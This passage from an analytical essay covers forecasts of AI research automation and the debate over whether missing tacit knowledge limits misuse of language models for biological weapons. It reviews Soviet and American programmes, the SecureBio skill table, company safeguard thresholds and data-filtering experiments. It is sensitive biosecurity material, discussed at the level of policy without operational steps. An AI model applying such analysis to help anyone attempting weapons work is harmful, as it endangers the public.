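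Other forecasters expect progress to keep accelerating. Cotra argues that if AI speeds up research, and that research produces better AI, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that this is possible and sees no clear bottleneck. He notes that METR observed none either, although Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report. The absence of a bottleneck so far is only modest evidence that none will appear. By Amdahl's law, the unautomated part of research hardly limits overall speed while AI does a small share of the work, and becomes the main limit only when AI does nearly all the rest.

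People who expect research taste to be the decisive skill that models still lack need to consider how quickly models may acquire it. Tests of research judgment found that models already learn something from published results about which ideas succeed, and a company has far better data on its own ideas. A company also gets results from AI experiments in hours or weeks, while a biologist may wait months. But the most valuable judgments concern the largest training runs, and there are only a few of those a year to learn from. Models will probably learn to make these judgments more slowly than they learned to write programs.

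### How earlier forecasts have done

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, forecasters predicted 40 per cent and the best model scored 40.7 per cent. They were also about right on a test of AI research engineering. On simple computer tasks, they predicted 60 per cent and models reached 72.6 per cent. Their largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where they predicted 62 per cent and models reached 82 per cent.

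Even people who measure AI professionally have had trouble forecasting its progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, describes a forecast that agents would still fail at half of 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. Within months the forecaster thought this was no longer plausible, because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In November, using a harder set of tasks, METR estimated that agents failed at half of 27-hour tasks, which was close to the original forecast.

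The large misses in these forecasts were all underestimates, so people should be wary of confident claims that progress will soon stall, including claims that a lack of tacit knowledge will stall it. The misses are much weaker evidence that tacit knowledge is unimportant. FrontierMath has checkable answers and needs no laboratory, so even someone who thinks tacit knowledge is important should have expected models to do well on it.

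Forecasts of research speed are more relevant. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. If METR's estimate of about two times is right, these forecasts were too low. But people at Anthropic were still supplying much of the judgment, so progress could double without the models having learned to exercise that judgment themselves.

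People inside AI companies may be better placed than outsiders to forecast automated AI research. They have an interest in predicting rapid progress, but they also see unreleased models and unpublished results, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Outside forecasters, like models trained on published text, lack some of the most useful evidence because it hasn't been published.

People who think tacit knowledge will slow AI research could make their view easier to test by forecasting how well models will do on the tasks where that knowledge should matter most. For example, they could predict how many tests designed by models in 2027 will be useful to METR's staff, who found none useful in November 2026.

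## What this means for the misuse of dangerous technical knowledge

Missing tacit knowledge slows down work on biological weapons, as it does AI research, and some scholars consider it one of the main reasons such weapons are rare. If they are right, a language model trained on everything published about these weapons is still of limited use to someone who wants to cause harm. Governments and AI companies may be relying too much on this barrier if those scholars are wrong.

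### Programmes that had the documents

The reassuring argument comes mainly from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, and Kathleen Vogel, who studies how social conditions shape technology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet weapons programmes for her 2014 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*.

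One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best examples, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, is a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and another site, in Kazakhstan, had to produce. The new site received extensive protocols and samples but could not make the weapon until the designers came to work alongside its staff. It took five years to achieve production, three of them apparently spent on experiments to adapt the process to local conditions, and the result differed from the original design. The designers could supply what their protocols left out, as Checkhov did in Glasgow, but they could not have known how the process would behave at a new site, so neither their documents nor their help could replace those experiments.

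Experience in civilian science did not transfer easily either. In the Hear This Idea episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet facility that opened in the 1970s with leading civilian specialists. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced people from another facility to train them. American scientists told her they had needed about two decades. She adds that expertise with one organism helps little with another, so a group that switches organisms after failing largely has to start again.

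Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013) describes similar problems in published science. It discusses a 2002 experiment that alarmed policymakers because anyone could read how the researchers had done it. Other people who tried to repeat the experiment had the written protocols and free access to the materials, but they failed because they had not learned to recognise by eye when one preparation was ready. Philip Egert's review in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reports that a more recent and equally controversial experiment, published as an eight-page article, took ten years to prepare and four to carry out. The roundtable contains four reviews of *Barriers to Bioweapons* and its author's reply.

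Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that no single person can hold all the knowledge needed to develop a weapon. Some of it belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. Development has several stages, each needing different skills, and she criticises studies of AI for looking only at the first.

Suppose a project has six stages, a team has an even chance of getting through each, and one failure ends the project. The team's chance of finishing is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. A tool that raises the chance at one stage to 90 per cent raises the overall chance to only 2.8 per cent, but one that does so at all six stages raises it to 53 per cent. Earlier technologies mostly helped with particular tasks, whereas a language model can give advice on any of them. The calculation supports her advice to look at the whole process, but not necessarily her conclusion that AI will make little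 difference.

### What else went wrong

The historical programmes did not test tacit knowledge by itself, because they had many other problems. *Barriers to Bioweapons* covers five of them:

| Programme | Advantages | Problems besides missing skill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading scientists, who could exchange ideas | Low priority, poor coordination, repeated reorganisation | Weapons that did not satisfy the military |
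| Soviet Union | Tens of thousands of staff and a long scientific tradition | Secrecy, political interference, falsified results | Weapons, but not the genetically engineered ones it wanted |
| Iraq | A reasonably strong scientific base at first | Political loyalists in place of experts, violence, secrecy | No working weapon |
| South Africa | Freedom from political and military control | A director who diverted resources for personal gain | No mass-casualty weapon |
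| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | Money, and more stability than most terrorist groups | Members chosen for loyalty, a disruptive move to avoid detection | Failure before the weapon stage |

The American programme is the most useful for separating these causes because it had few of the Soviet programme's barriers to sharing know-how. According to the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), its scientists could talk to colleagues in universities, companies and allied countries. But military and political leaders disagreed about what the weapons were for, so the programme's disappointing results are weak evidence that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle. Its scientists say they needed two decades, which is better evidence.

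Alexander Montgomery, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, makes a similar point about the Soviet programme. It was so badly run that he wonders how it produced anything, so its failure with genetic engineering is weak evidence of what a competent team could do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that skill, management and politics act together and that nobody should single out one cause. This is a reasonable reading of the history, but it makes it hard to predict what would happen if a new technology removed only one obstacle.

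Another reviewer, Jacques Hymans, objects that the book never clearly defines success. He points out that the South African programme did supply weapons for assassinations, which was its main task. He also notes that a Soviet facility had an accidental release in 1979, years before the programme had what the book calls a finished weapon, and that the release might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been different. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that the release was an accident and that she counts only weapons able to cause mass casualties when delivered. Her evidence is therefore stronger for large military weapons than for smaller or less controlled harm.

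The sample is also small. It contains only one terrorist group, which she says operated more like a state than most such groups do. And historians can study only the programmes they know about.

### The argument that the barrier is low

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper for RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey think that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse creates a false sense of security. They examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. From this and other cases, they list what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can put these elements into words. They then question three models from 2024 about a difficult biological task, judge the guidance accurate, and conclude that such models could already guide motivated users.

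The Norwegian case shows that some people without scientific training can do hard technical work. It is weak evidence of how often amateurs succeed, because those who try and give up seldom become known. The case also involved chemistry, which avoids the problem that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises most, the unpredictable behaviour of living organisms.

The evidence about the models came from dialogues, and a specialist can judge a model's answers in a way that a beginner cannot. The Active Site trial counts against Brent and McKelvey's conclusion, because it used newer models and found no increase in the number of participants who finished. It does not settle the matter, because it lasted eight weeks and someone determined to cause harm might persist for much longer.

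SecureBio makes a different case. Jia and colleagues, who describe themselves as having about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They rank these by how long each takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with a supervisor, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
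| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are a real barrier to beginners, but say the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, which many people already have. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition in engineering organisms.

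These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but students normally learn it from teachers, who correct their mistakes. Better evidence comes from beginners without teachers, such as the Active Site participants who learned to grow cells. Anthropic ran a much smaller trial in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic tasks. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign that Anthropic's model helped, but says that everyone did surprisingly well, including those without it. Both results support the upper rows of SecureBio's table. But few of the Active Site participants finished all three core tasks, so a beginner who can learn each basic skill may not soon be able to combine them.

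SecureBio's argument depends mostly on the claim that basic skills are enough for serious harm. Outsiders can hardly check this claim, because evidence detailed enough to settle it would be dangerous to publish.

The Soviet site in Kazakhstan had to adapt a protocol to local conditions, the kind of work in the fourth row of the table, and the three years it took fit SecureBio's estimate of months to years. The two sides therefore disagree less about how long skills take to learn than about which skills a harmful outcome requires. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is considering a weapon that has passed through every stage of development, while Jia and colleagues are asking about the easiest way to do serious damage.

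She also disputes that a model can supply the missing skills, because people who lack basic knowledge of a field cannot tell when the model is wrong, and because even perfect instructions are only explicit knowledge. The first point fits the Active Site trial, but it becomes weaker as models make fewer mistakes. The second will hold for longer, though a beginner with perfect instructions and time to practise may still learn a good deal.

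### Beginners, trained scientists and states

The importance of tacit knowledge depends on who is trying. A rough way to express the risk is:

expected successes = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds

A lack of skill lowers the chance that an attempt at misuse will succeed, while a lack of intent, many laws and police investigations reduce the number of attempts. Even a small chance of success matters if there are enough attempts. If each of 100 independent attempts had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63 per cent.

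A lack of knowledge and skill is probably the main obstacle for beginners. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that models make information easier for non-experts to access, but that limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill remain significant barriers. Harvard's Belfer Center considers the most immediate misuse risk from AI to be that it lowers barriers for inexperienced people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit technical knowledge too. Their experiment cannot show this, because beginners did all its tasks on a computer.

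A beginner planning harm would also face practical obstacles that trials remove, such as finding money and a place to work, and getting materials without attracting attention. Anthropic argues that cheaper equipment and services have made materials less of a bottleneck.

Trained scientists already have the basic skills and can judge a model's answers. The same review suggests that people with even basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners do, because they can ask more precise questions. They still lack experience specific to weapons, which the Soviet specialists took five years to gain, and one scientist is unlikely to have every skill a project needs. But the main protection against trained scientists seems to be that hardly any of them want to build a weapon. Universities have taught laboratory skills to hundreds of thousands of people, and attacks have remained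 extremely rare. If basic skill were the only obstacle, we would expect to have seen many more attacks.

Help for beginners is more worrying in one respect, because far more people lack a biology degree than have one. People who want to cause mass harm are rare in any group, but a model that made beginners as capable as graduates would greatly increase the number of people who could cause such harm if they wanted to.

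A group's intent to build a weapon can also depend on how difficult it believes the task is. Egert's review quotes al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who wrote that the group had become interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Exaggerating what AI can do may therefore encourage attempts. Montgomery, by contrast, suggests letting hostile groups waste their efforts on weapons that won't work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees, because what is impossible in one setting may be possible in another, and a group left alone has time to learn.

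States have money and can usually hire or train scientists, so missing tacit knowledge delays them more than it stops them. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), count only about two dozen countries that have had organised biological weapons programmes since the start of the twentieth century, with a peak of ten at once in the late 1970s. Most of these programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon. They think states have held back mainly because the weapons have little military use. Governments cannot control or aim the effects, so the weapons are a poor substitute for others, and treaties are easier to accept when they ban something of little value.

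That explanation is plausible, but a weapon's usefulness partly depends on technology. A model that made such weapons easier to control could change what governments want, as well as what they can do. Cross and Carus see no sign of this, since the number of state programmes has fallen during decades of rapid progress in biology. But they admit that intelligence agencies have often been wrong, and that the United States greatly underestimated the Soviet programme near the end of the Cold War.

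A small organised group with money falls between these cases. It may intend harm and be able to buy equipment, but secrecy prevents it from recruiting openly or asking outside experts for help. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that even the threat of an inspection or police raid could make a programme stop work or move, which broke up teams and lost their knowledge. She therefore wants stronger export controls and inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons. A language model could weaken these obstacles, because it can answer questions in private and its information remains available after a team breaks up. However, it would not preserve the team's practical skill, and its developer can make it refuse requests or monitor for suspicious ones.

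### How AI companies decide

AI companies have to set their safeguards before anyone has settled these arguments. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections meant to keep the model from helping with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The company said it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would give meaningful help to people with a basic scientific or technical background, although it had not shown that the model would enable anyone to make such a weapon.

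Part of the reason was a set of trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical attack. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet and made far fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. The company was uncertain whether the need for tacit knowledge might make the model safe, and decided not to rely on it.

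OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

This approach makes sense if the possible harm is far greater than the burden of the safeguards. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to starting from the worst case. She wants researchers to study what scientists can actually do with AI before governments write rules for it. Her objection has some merit, because safeguards also restrict useful work. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic withholds some of its most capable model's biological research abilities from general access, including ones that help to develop drugs. But the studies she wants take time. When the Active Site results appeared in 2026, companies had already released better models than those in the trial.

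Anthropic's more recent assessments use two thresholds. CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5, a model from 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic reached the same overall conclusion about Claude Opus 5.

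Anthropic again concluded that the later Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the question was whether the model would let a well-resourced team do without extremely specialised experts. MCNAIR's outside reviewers point out that the assessment depends heavily on tests involving people, which are slow to run. They know of no new automated test for this threshold since May 2026.

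The thresholds shift attention from beginners, who dominate the public argument, to experts. Once a company assumes that its model can help people with basic training, the remaining question is whether it can also help experts, who already have laboratory skill and can recognise bad advice. They might still lack the kind of judgment listed at the bottom of SecureBio's table, which takes years to acquire. Evidence that beginners struggle in a laboratory gives little reassurance that a model could not supply that judgment.

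Opinions outside the companies vary. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, accepts that AI could contribute to biological weapons but thinks the possibility "remains distant". Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of safeguards in August 2026, told Axios that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed, but that AI was advancing very fast in biology. Anthropic's statement about well-resourced groups suggests that the possibility is less distant for them. But that statement rests on the company's own tests, and nobody has published a laboratory trial showing how much such a group would gain.

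### Removing dangerous texts

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) includes removing information among its priority safeguards. Experiments that remove specialised texts also help to show where a model's knowledge comes from. If the model does just as well without them, it must be working out the answers from general science.

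In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. These models did much worse on questions about biological threats than models trained on unfiltered text, and about as well on other subjects. They were also slow to learn the missing material when the researchers later trained them on it. They could still use relevant information when it appeared in the prompt, so they lacked particular knowledge rather than the ability to reason about biology.

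These models learned the dangerous knowledge largely from a limited set of specialised documents and could not reconstruct it from the rest of biology. But they were tiny by the standards of late 2026, and *Connecting the Dots* showed that models can sometimes infer a fact that no document states. A much larger model might therefore recover more of what a filter removes. The tests also used only written questions, so they measured explicit knowledge and not whether the model could help someone with lab work.

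Filtering also removes some information that people need to develop vaccines and treatments. Guerra suggests giving only legitimate scientists access to the most sensitive data, and a developer could do something similar with separate models.

Keeping dangerous documents out of models gives less protection if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that much of what a weapons programme needs is tacit knowledge that was never written down, because filtering then removes only part of what a group would have to learn. It matters more if Jia and colleagues are right that beginners can pick up the necessary laboratory skills within months, because written knowledge is then a larger share of the remaining barrier.
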